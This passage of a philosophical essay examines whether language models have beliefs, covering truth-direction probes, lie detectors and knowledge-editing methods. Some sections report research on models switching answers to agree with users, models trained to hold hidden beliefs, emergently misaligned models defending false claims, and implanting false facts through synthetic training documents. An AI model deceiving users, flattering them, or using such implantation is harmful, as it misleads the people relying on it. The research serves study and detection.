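The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that eliminativists do not need an agreed theory of reference, because almost everyone accepts that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. These examples answer general scepticism about the distinction between words that refer and words that don't. They help less with belief, because the two sides disagree about whether beliefs are more like demons or planets.

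### Measuring how much of the old theory survives

Ramsey and colleagues had said that no general rule separates theory changes that keep the old entities from those that discard them. In the early 1990s the philosopher John Bickle argued that formal work on reduction could supply such a rule. He treated a theory as a set of models, or structures that represent how things might be, rather than a set of sentences. Roughly, we find a counterpart of the old theory's models within the new theory and see how much the old models need correcting. The less correction they need, the stronger the case for keeping the old entities. Bickle concluded that Ramsey and colleagues were wrong to deny that there was such a rule, but largely right that connectionism could eliminate the propositional attitudes.

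Phlogiston is a hard case for such a measure. If we replace "gives off phlogiston" with "takes up oxygen", much of the old theory is true. Burning and rusting are still similar processes, and a candle in a closed jar still goes out because of a change in the air. If we measured only this structure, we might conclude that we should keep phlogiston. To get the right result, we have to give a lot of weight to the claim that something leaves the burning object.

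The same problem arises for belief. In the imagined discovery about memory, some of what common sense says about beliefs is true and some is not:

| Common-sense claim | True of the imagined network? |
|---|---|
| People keep information when they are not using it | Yes |
| Seeing things adds to this information | Yes |
| The information guides what people do | Yes |
| One belief can have an effect while another has none | No |
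| One belief can disappear while the rest remain | No |

If every claim counts equally, three-fifths of this small theory survives. If the last two count three times as much as the others, only a third does. Bickle's method can make such comparisons more exact, but someone still has to decide how much each claim matters, and Lycan and the eliminativists disagree about that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Bickle stressed that many theory changes fall between complete reduction and complete elimination. But a theory change's position on that scale does not show at what point the old entities stop existing.

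### What is left if the question is partly verbal

David Papineau, whose view Cohnitz discusses, allows for definitions that are vague in this way. Some of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of a term, some do not, and some are borderline. If separateness is borderline for "belief", there may be no fact about whether the word refers to anything in the imagined network. An eliminativist who says it does not is then making the word more precise in one direction and Lycan in the other, and neither has discovered anything the other missed.

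Lycan compares the word "believe" to the word "solid". Physicists found that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, so it is not solid in the sense of being completely filled with matter, but it is still solid in the sense of being hard and having no visible gaps. Lycan allows that science might force us to distinguish two senses of "believe" in the same way, although he thinks no eliminativist argument has yet done so.

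Other discoveries would leave much less room for a dispute about words. If Martians controlled everyone's speech and movements from a distance, nothing inside people would play the role of belief or be a good candidate for what the word had always referred to. If neuroscientists found a separate state for each thing a person believes, with the right causes and effects, both accounts would imply that beliefs exist. For cases between these two, saying which of the properties in the table a system has is more informative than saying whether it has beliefs.

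The theory of reference may affect the verdict on language models differently. On the descriptive account, a model has beliefs if its states play the role of beliefs closely enough, whatever they are made of. On the causal-historical account, people introduced the word "belief" to refer to something in human beings, and perhaps in animals, so a model has beliefs only if its states are of the same kind. If that kind turned out to be biological, people would have beliefs but a language model would not, even if its states played the role perfectly.

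## Truth directions and the search for beliefs inside language models

Whatever "belief" refers to, a realist about language models' beliefs has to find an internal difference between statements a model accepts and statements it merely represents. Since 2022, researchers have looked for this difference mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers train similar classifiers on brain scans. Each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas anyone who runs a language model on their own machine can read every activation exactly.

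### How a linear probe works

Imagine a layer with only two units. An experimenter gives the model four statements and records the two activations at the end of each.

| Statement | True? | Activations | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | (−2, −1) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | (−2, 1) | −3 | 1 |
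| Paris is not in France | No | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 |

Suppose she starts with only the two statements that lack "not". She subtracts the false one's activations from the true one's and gets (4, 2), which is the same direction as (2, 1). A statement's score is how far its activations lie along this direction, so "Paris is in France" scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1, or 5. Many linear probes turn the score *s* into a probability of truth with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), which gives 0.993 for a score of 5 and 0.007 for −5.

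The probe classifies the first two statements correctly but gets the negated ones wrong, giving the true one a probability of 0.05 and the false one 0.95. It fails because it relies mostly on the first unit, which depends only on whether the city and the country belong together. The direction (0, 1) sorts all four statements correctly, but nothing in the first two statements would have led her to prefer it.

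Real probes work the same way in thousands of dimensions, and experimenters fit the direction to hundreds or thousands of labelled statements. They usually record the activations at a statement's last token, because attention can combine information from the whole statement by that point.

### Why decoding is not enough

Even the right direction might carry information the model never uses. If the next layer read only the first unit, the model's response to a statement would depend on whether the city and country belong together, and the truth value in the second unit would have no effect.

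Something like this happens in real models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When asked to judge statements, the models answered "False" almost every time, although probes on their activations could separate true statements from false ones about as well as a probe can. Further training corrected the models' answers but didn't make the probes more accurate.

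An experimenter can test whether a model uses information in its activations by changing them and running the rest of the model. In the two-unit example, she would change "Paris is in France" from (2, 1) to (2, −1). If the model then classifies the statement as false, it was using the second unit.

Othello-GPT passed a test of this kind. When researchers edited its activations to alter the board they represented, its moves changed to fit the new board. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, because the rules of Othello determine which moves the edit should make legal or illegal. A player must trap the opponent's discs between two of her own, so changing the colour of one disc can change which moves are legal.

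Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare changing a model's belief with changing its representation of grammar. If an experimenter changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". It is harder to say what should follow from changing a belief, because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, which will use them differently.

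### The first searches

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model takes to be true without giving the probe any right answers. They turned each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a statement *x*⁺ that answers yes and a statement *x*⁻ that answers no. They then trained a probe to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

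(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities unless it is zero. On its own, the second term would allow a probe to give every statement a probability of zero, which the first term penalises.

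| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the last two rows show, the method separates statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test questions and scored the method by the more accurate one.

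Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of the sets, the probes' average accuracy was 71.2 percent. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent, after a correction for favouring one answer over the other, and probes trained on the right answers averaged 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers, those of UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. So the model's activations still contained information that its answers no longer reflected.

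Some properties other than truth also belong to exactly one of a statement and its negation. For example, if a probe gave a probability of 1 to whichever statement most Westerners believe and 0 to its negation, both terms would be zero for every question with a majority view. Herrmann and Levinstein use this example to argue that consistency alone cannot identify belief, and note that Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and then assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

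Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the problem occurs in practice. They tested the method of Burns and colleagues along with probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements, none of which contained a negation. Neither method was reliable on sentences rephrased with "not". On a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when negated statements were added, even after some training on other negated sentences.

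In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a single truth direction with a method like the subtraction above, using the average activations for many true and false statements. Their directions carried over to new topics and some new sentence structures. They also asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true and shifted its activations along the direction. This could make the model treat true statements as false and false ones as true. But the directions for plain and negated statements about cities differed, and Marks and Tegmark considered the possibility that models have no unified representation of truth.

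The two-unit example imitates an explanation that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true statements from false ones whether or not the statements are negated, and another along which negation reverses the order of true and false. A probe trained only on statements without negation picks up a mixture of the two. Their classifier, which takes both directions into account, sorted simple statements with 94 percent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 percent accuracy.

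### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so that accepting a statement goes with rejecting its negation, and rewording makes no difference.
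- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

The evidence that probes are accurate is good for simple facts and weaker for statements that take several steps to check. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from the fourth of its 32 layers. Probes for statements about how many cities in a list of five are in Germany reached only 0.82. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could count the cities, so the lower score may only show that the model often had no settled answer.

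How coherently a probe classifies statements depends on the layer it is trained on. Between the fourth and tenth layers, probes trained on plain statements scored close to 0 on negated ones, which means they got nearly all of them backwards. By the middle layers they worked for both kinds, and at layer 25 they also worked for conjunctions. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, the two directions were about equally important, which suggests that their second dimension belongs to a stage in the model's processing. It is not surprising that a model needs several layers to combine a fact with a "not", so the early failures are less damaging to the idea that models represent truth. But an experimenter who chooses the wrong layer may mistake an association between words for a belief.

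Recent papers disagree most about uniformity. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the others. In the smaller Llama model, however, a probe trained to compare two cities scored 0.57 on the lists of five, while a probe trained on those lists scored 0.82. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the old one.

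Ying and colleagues argue that a shared direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly between subjects, since a probe trained on one subject may have missed it. When they trained a probe on all their subjects at once, it did well on all of them. They conclude that general directions coexist with directions specific to one subject or a few.

A model that fails the standard of uniformity may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal and in some sense have beliefs without one representation for them all. They include the standard partly because a representation that changed with every subject would be of little help to researchers.

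Lies do seem easier to detect in larger models, at least in simple cases. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

The standard of use is the hardest to assess. Marks and Tegmark's intervention shows that their direction affects whether a model calls a statement true or false when asked, but beliefs should also guide the model's other behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella.

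*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies all four standards and reports that shifting activations along probe directions reliably changes what models do, but that their coherence is only moderate. Ying and colleagues found less encouraging results with 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the probability a model gave to the right answer to the probability it gave to a wrong one. Steering along subject-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, but steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. They suggest that the probe may have built the general direction by combining specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the model does not use the most uniform representation.

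### What the direction follows

"Paris is in France" is true, widely repeated and presumably accepted by any large language model, so researchers cannot use it to tell which of these three properties a probe responds to. They have to find sentences that have some of these properties but not others.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play people with outdated views, using ten historical figures and five invented types from various periods. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They set the probe's scale so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1.

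Sturgeon and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 examples of a character's speech, after which it nearly always identified itself as the character. But false claims that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale. When the researchers had the model assert such a claim and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim 14 percent of the time. This suggests that the model was mostly acting a part.

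They also trained models that show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. In these models, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards the true end. The misaligned Llama model defended false claims more often (56 percent) than ordinary truths (35 percent). The facts had not changed, so the probe measures, at least in part, the model's own view.

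Another result suggests that it also measures plausibility. The outdated claims scored 0.43 after the role-play training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it. That is high for false claims, since ordinary falsehoods average 0 on this scale. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, or to something else that plausible falsehoods share with truths.

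After a more intensive method of character training, the same Llama model defended its character's outdated beliefs 62 percent of the time, slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its false claims. But the probe scores for the outdated beliefs rose by only 0.12. On Schwitzgebel's account, steadily defending a claim counts towards believing it, whatever the probe shows. A realist might say that the model has learned to argue for something it does not accept. The probe cannot settle this disagreement, because how far we should trust it depends on how well it matches what we would otherwise count as belief.

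The range of statements that share a direction is also a reason for caution. Ying and colleagues' data counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and also "I told the jury the correct information", because it describes doing the right thing. Someone can know what happens in the novel and also know that Frodo never existed. A direction that groups fictional events, good conduct and facts about boiling water may represent something broader than belief, something like correctness by whatever standard the sentence brings to mind.

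Probes work least well on what a model says under social pressure. Ying and colleagues asked models science questions, then asked again after the user had claimed expertise and stated an answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth were poor at distinguishing when the large Llama model switched to agree with the user from when it kept its answer. They scored 0.62 on this model and 0.74 on its base version. Ying and colleagues treat the switch as a lie, but the model might sometimes have been persuaded, in which case it was not lying.

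Other tests avoid this problem but give no more reason for confidence. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested did not reliably pick out the falsehoods. Cooney trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. A detector that read the written reasoning remained accurate, though partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there.

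### An attitude without separate beliefs

Suppose that a single direction in a model's activations marks the statements the model accepts, and that the model uses this direction. The direction would then serve part of the function of Fodor's belief box. A statement's position along it would show that the model took the statement to be true, while the rest of the activation pattern would represent which statement it was. A realist about beliefs needs this distinction between attitude and content.

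A truth direction would not give the model a separate state for each belief. In the two-unit example, every true statement has the same second activation, whether it is about Paris or about the refrigerator where Henry left his keys. An experimenter who removed that unit would erase the difference between true and false for every statement at once, whereas Henry forgot only one thing. She could reverse the activation for one statement, but only while the model was processing it. The next time the statement came up, the unchanged weights would produce the old value.

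For the same reason, a truth direction does not explain standing beliefs, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials. A model's activations do not encode whether kangaroos are marsupials until something in the text makes that relevant. The truth direction is therefore not the covert code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their argument.

It is also uncertain whether the attitude would be belief. Chalmers distinguishes belief from supposition, as when someone supposes that it is raining to work out whether a match would be cancelled. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that putting a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies the statement. A believer would also change her mind if she took the premise as evidence. But if the classification changes just as much when the premise is explicitly imaginary, the direction marks what follows from the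 context, and the model would need something else to mark what it believes.

Othello-GPT comes closer to having separate states, because researchers can change what it represents about particular squares. But an Othello board has only 64 squares. A language can express too many propositions for each to have its own direction, so a language model has to represent most of them by combining reusable concepts.

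To read such a proposition, a researcher must find out how the model has combined the concepts. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, if a prompt says that Anna is a nurse and Ben is a pilot, finding all four concepts in the activations does not show which person has which job.

Jiahai Feng and colleagues developed propositional probes to read propositions from a model's activations. Chalmers lists their 2024 work among existing attempts to do this. The probes identify concepts in the activations and then determine which of them the model has bound together. If a probe recovers "Anna is a nurse" and "Ben is a pilot" as two items, the model has something much more like two separate states than a shared truth direction can provide. To confirm that the model uses these pairings, an experimenter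 could swap them and check that the model now outputs that Anna is a pilot.

This is only a partial answer to Ramsey and colleagues. The bindings show which propositions a model represents, but not which of them it accepts. To recover anything like a belief, a researcher would need to combine a propositional probe with a reliable sign of acceptance. Even then, she would find only what is active as the model processes the current text, and would miss most of what it has learned, which is stored in its weights.

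## What editing a single fact does to a language model

In knowledge editing, researchers change a trained language model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact. They then ask it about other things to find out whether one fact can come or go alone, as Henry's memory of his keys did. This compares one network before and after the edit, rather than two separate networks like A and B.

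A realist about the model's beliefs should hope that the edit leaves unrelated facts alone and changes the answers that depend on the edited fact.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that vector carried information needed to predict "Seattle".

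They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only the outputs of feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only those of attention recovered up to 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

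### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts in one of these layers. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward network, *W*, as a memory. A vector *k* that represents the subject goes in as a key, and the product *Wk* comes out as a value, which contains what the layer adds about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the Space Needle's key, *k*\*, and searches for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with

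*W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

The matrix *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and ROME uses it to limit how much the edit disturbs other memories. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

In the simplest case, every key has length 1 and *C* is the identity matrix, so *C* drops out. The new matrix is then *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ. For any other key *k*, the output changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) times the overlap between *k*\* and *k*, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the edit adds (10, −5) to its value.

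| Subject | Key | Overlap with the edited key | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle | (1, 0) | 1 | (10, −5) |
| Another landmark | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (6, −3) |
| Kangaroos | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The other landmark receives 0.6 of the change, although nobody meant to edit it. Whether its city also changes depends on what later layers do with the altered value. The four-weight network avoided this problem because its two cues were at right angles. A large model covers far more subjects than a layer has dimensions, so many of its keys must overlap. A realistic *C* reduces the overlap that matters but cannot remove all of it.

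The key also represents the Space Needle rather than the proposition that it is in Seattle, so the same value has to supply the building's height and architect too. ROME therefore searches for a value that barely changes how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", but this constraint does not protect each of the other facts separately.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. After nearly every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, as it did on 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was the more probable one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer on the new statement reduced this to 40.4 percent. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented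 the first vaccine. But it placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics, close to the field it had given him before the edit.

ROME's edits work in only one direction, even though each looks like a change to a single belief. Changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is" does not change how it continues "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. Similarly, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name.

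### Whether a successful edit finds the stored fact

ROME's success does not show that it edits the place where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, reproduces correctly, and edited each fact at several different layers. The edits did not reliably work best at the layers where tracing had located the fact.

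At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing a fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some of them do. An edit to one layer may then override what the others contribute without removing it. A clean edit therefore shows that a network can acquire a new answer with little disturbance, but not that the old fact was stored as a separate item.

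The edited fact may be more separate than the facts around it. Anyone who kept the matrix that ROME added could subtract it and restore the old weights exactly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, explains how the form of the change can reveal which layer and relation somebody edited. Nobody has shown that ordinary training leaves such a mark for each fact.

### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a more demanding test that checks six things after an edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

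| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
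| Relation specificity | Prince still has the same mother |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The models nearly always gave the edited fact when its subject was called by another name. In GPT-2, however, ROME scored only 26.5 percent on logical generalisation and about 38 percent on each kind of compositionality.

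Its score for relation specificity was only 37.6 percent. On average, more than six in ten of the model's correct answers about other facts on the same subject became wrong after the edit. Meng and colleagues had missed most of this damage because they checked facts about similar subjects, not other facts about the edited one. We would expect this low score if the key stands for a whole subject.

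Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, asked edited language models questions that take several steps to answer. Suppose one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain for 84.6 percent of the questions, but answered only 7.4 percent correctly, or 19.9 percent when it wrote out its reasoning.

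Before editing, the model could state every fact in its chains but answered only 40.5 percent of the questions correctly, so the 7.4 percent should be compared with that figure rather than with 100 percent. *DeepEdit* found in 2024 that the answer key for a 3,000-question version of the test was wrong for 998 questions when all the edits applied at once, because one question's edits changed another's answer. Zhong and colleagues later corrected that version. The error does not explain the 7.4 percent, since they had edited the model for each question separately.

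Some multi-step failures may occur because the model reaches the step that needs the edited fact too late. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning has to identify *WALL-E*'s creator before it can look up his employer, and by then its computation may have passed the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore tests edits to the first and second steps separately and tries repeating an edit in several layers.

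### Later methods and repeated edits

Damage can also build up. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives mathematically that successive edits interfere with both the model's original knowledge and earlier edits. How much they interfere depends on how much the stored items overlap. The paper found such overlap in every language model it examined, though it suggests that larger, sparser models would suffer less.

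Newer methods try to prevent the damage or supply the missing consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, and calls logical generalisation the hardest part of the problem. But if the editing method works out the consequences and adds them, correct answers do not show that the model would have inferred them itself. Other methods keep part of the new information outside the original weights. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) reports an average of 36.5 percent on MQuAKE's questions for GPT-J, compared with 26.3 percent for ROME under the same conditions.

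The problem persists in more recent models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports relation specificity between 41 and 65 percent for models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right, scored between 51 and 73 percent. The paper warns against comparing these figures closely, because each covers only the edits that worked, in some cases as few as 18. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) proposes a way to predict ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes another way of editing a fact together with its neighbours.

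### Teaching a false fact with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared direct edits with a method closer to ordinary learning. They implanted 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One method was AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to confine each change to directions that other stored facts do not use. Another put the claim in the prompt. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

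AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of the claim without the rest. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits. A persuasive prompt made the model use the claim, but the model often stopped using it when challenged.

Training on documents worked much better. The model used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the claim affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept to the claim even when the researchers warned it that its training had included something false, or when another model argued with it for four turns. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, although stricter probes could distinguish many of them from real knowledge.

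Training established claims less firmly when they contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, that model is an in-between case of belief.

These results show that a network can take in a false claim and apply it widely. They are weaker evidence that it can gain one belief without gaining others. The documents described a world in which the claim was true, with background, supporting reasons and some of its implications, so the model learned a set of connected claims. When it was trained without the web texts and a special tag at the start of each document, it also tended to bring up the false claim when answering unrelated questions.

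### Two failures that point in opposite directions

If an edit to one fact damages a model's answers about unrelated facts, that counts against discreteness. For example, if an edit that gives Prince a brother stops the model from correctly naming his mother, the model does not store these facts as separately as common sense takes beliefs to be stored.

When an edit fails to change what follows from the edited fact, this suggests nearly the opposite, that the model stores facts too separately. If a model outputs that Carminowe is Prince's brother, but not that Prince is Carminowe's brother, it may have only associations between words rather than beliefs. An eliminativist can use this against the claim that the model has beliefs, but not as evidence for Ramsey and colleagues' claim that distributed networks store nothing separately.

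The two failures may have a common source. ROME's formula spreads a change to subjects with similar keys, but the facts that follow from the edited one may involve subjects whose keys are not similar. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also traces unwanted side effects to correlations in the model's activation space. When a person changes her mind, we expect her other opinions to change where she has a reason to change them, whereas an edit seems to change a model's answers partly according to similarities in its internal representations.

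The two failures are also hard to tell apart in practice. If the store were simply piecemeal, a model that missed a consequence would give its old answer. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method, and the old answer accounted for at most 32 percent of the failures in any combination. In the other cases, the model gave no definite answer or made a new mistake. The share of old answers would probably be higher among missed consequences alone, since the old answer was correct for some of the test questions.

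These failures are partly due to the editing methods. Cohen and colleagues also gave models the new fact in a prompt that began "Imagine that". With this prompt, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters scored 29 points higher on average than it did with ROME. The model could work out many consequences of the fact when it read it, but not when ROME inserted it into a layer. If a surgeon rewired a woman to say "Paris" whenever anyone asked where the Space Needle is, we would not expect her other opinions to adjust, and we would not conclude that she had never had beliefs.

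Folk psychology also allows people to miss consequences of what they believe. Someone who knows that her friend has moved to Lisbon may still post his birthday card to the old address. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can be rational, because nobody has time to think through everything that follows from each new fact. But the woman with the card will see her mistake as soon as somebody mentions Lisbon. If she accepted that Carminowe was Prince's brother and denied, after thinking about it, that Prince was Carminowe's, we would doubt that she understood the word "brother". Missing an immediate consequence is therefore much stronger evidence against belief than failing to follow a chain of four facts.

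### Whether there is a correct way to revise

Hase and colleagues argue that researchers often cannot say what an edited model ought to answer. Suppose a model is edited to say that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. Similarly, if a model is edited to say that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can say how it should answer when asked what the Apollo astronauts brought back. The right answer also depends on the model's background beliefs, which researchers rarely check, and on the source of the new information, which an edit leaves out.

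This objection applies to some of MQuAKE's questions. James Watt died in 1819, so if he created *WALL-E*, much else must be different, and it is not obvious that he still worked for the University of Glasgow. The expected answer depends on everything else staying the same. The objection is much weaker for a question such as whether Carminowe's siblings include Prince.

To get round the problem, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They trained a small transformer on 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, where, for example, a person's education affects what they probably do for a living. They then edited single facts in the model and compared it with an ideal reasoner that follows the rules of probability. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood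 producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not update the occupation.

In cases like this, where the edit should also have changed a second answer, the model gave the edited answer 100 percent of the time but the right second answer only 1 percent of the time. Its accuracy about other people and things hardly changed. This is a clear example of a store that is too piecemeal, but the model was a poor reasoner even before the edit. It had memorised sentences containing "not" and "and" without learning what these words mean, so it may have been unable to draw consequences from any fact, edited or not. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

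### What an edit would have to show

The best evidence that a language model stores beliefs separately would come from deleting a fact, because replacing it may only override the old answer without removing it. An experimenter would delete one fact that the model had learned in ordinary training. Without further edits, the model should keep its other facts about the same subject and become less confident in whatever depended on the deleted one. The experimenter would also have to repeat this for many facts without the damage building up. If even one model passed this test, that would be enough to show that a distributed network can store beliefs separately.

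Failed edits support the opposite conclusion less directly, because a crude method could do damage however the model stores facts. An eliminativist would need to show that very different methods all damage unrelated facts, even in models that reason well about a fact when it is in the prompt. She would also need a reason to think that no better method could avoid the damage. The derivation in *Knowledge in Superposition* is a step towards such a reason, but it implies that interference is a matter of degree.

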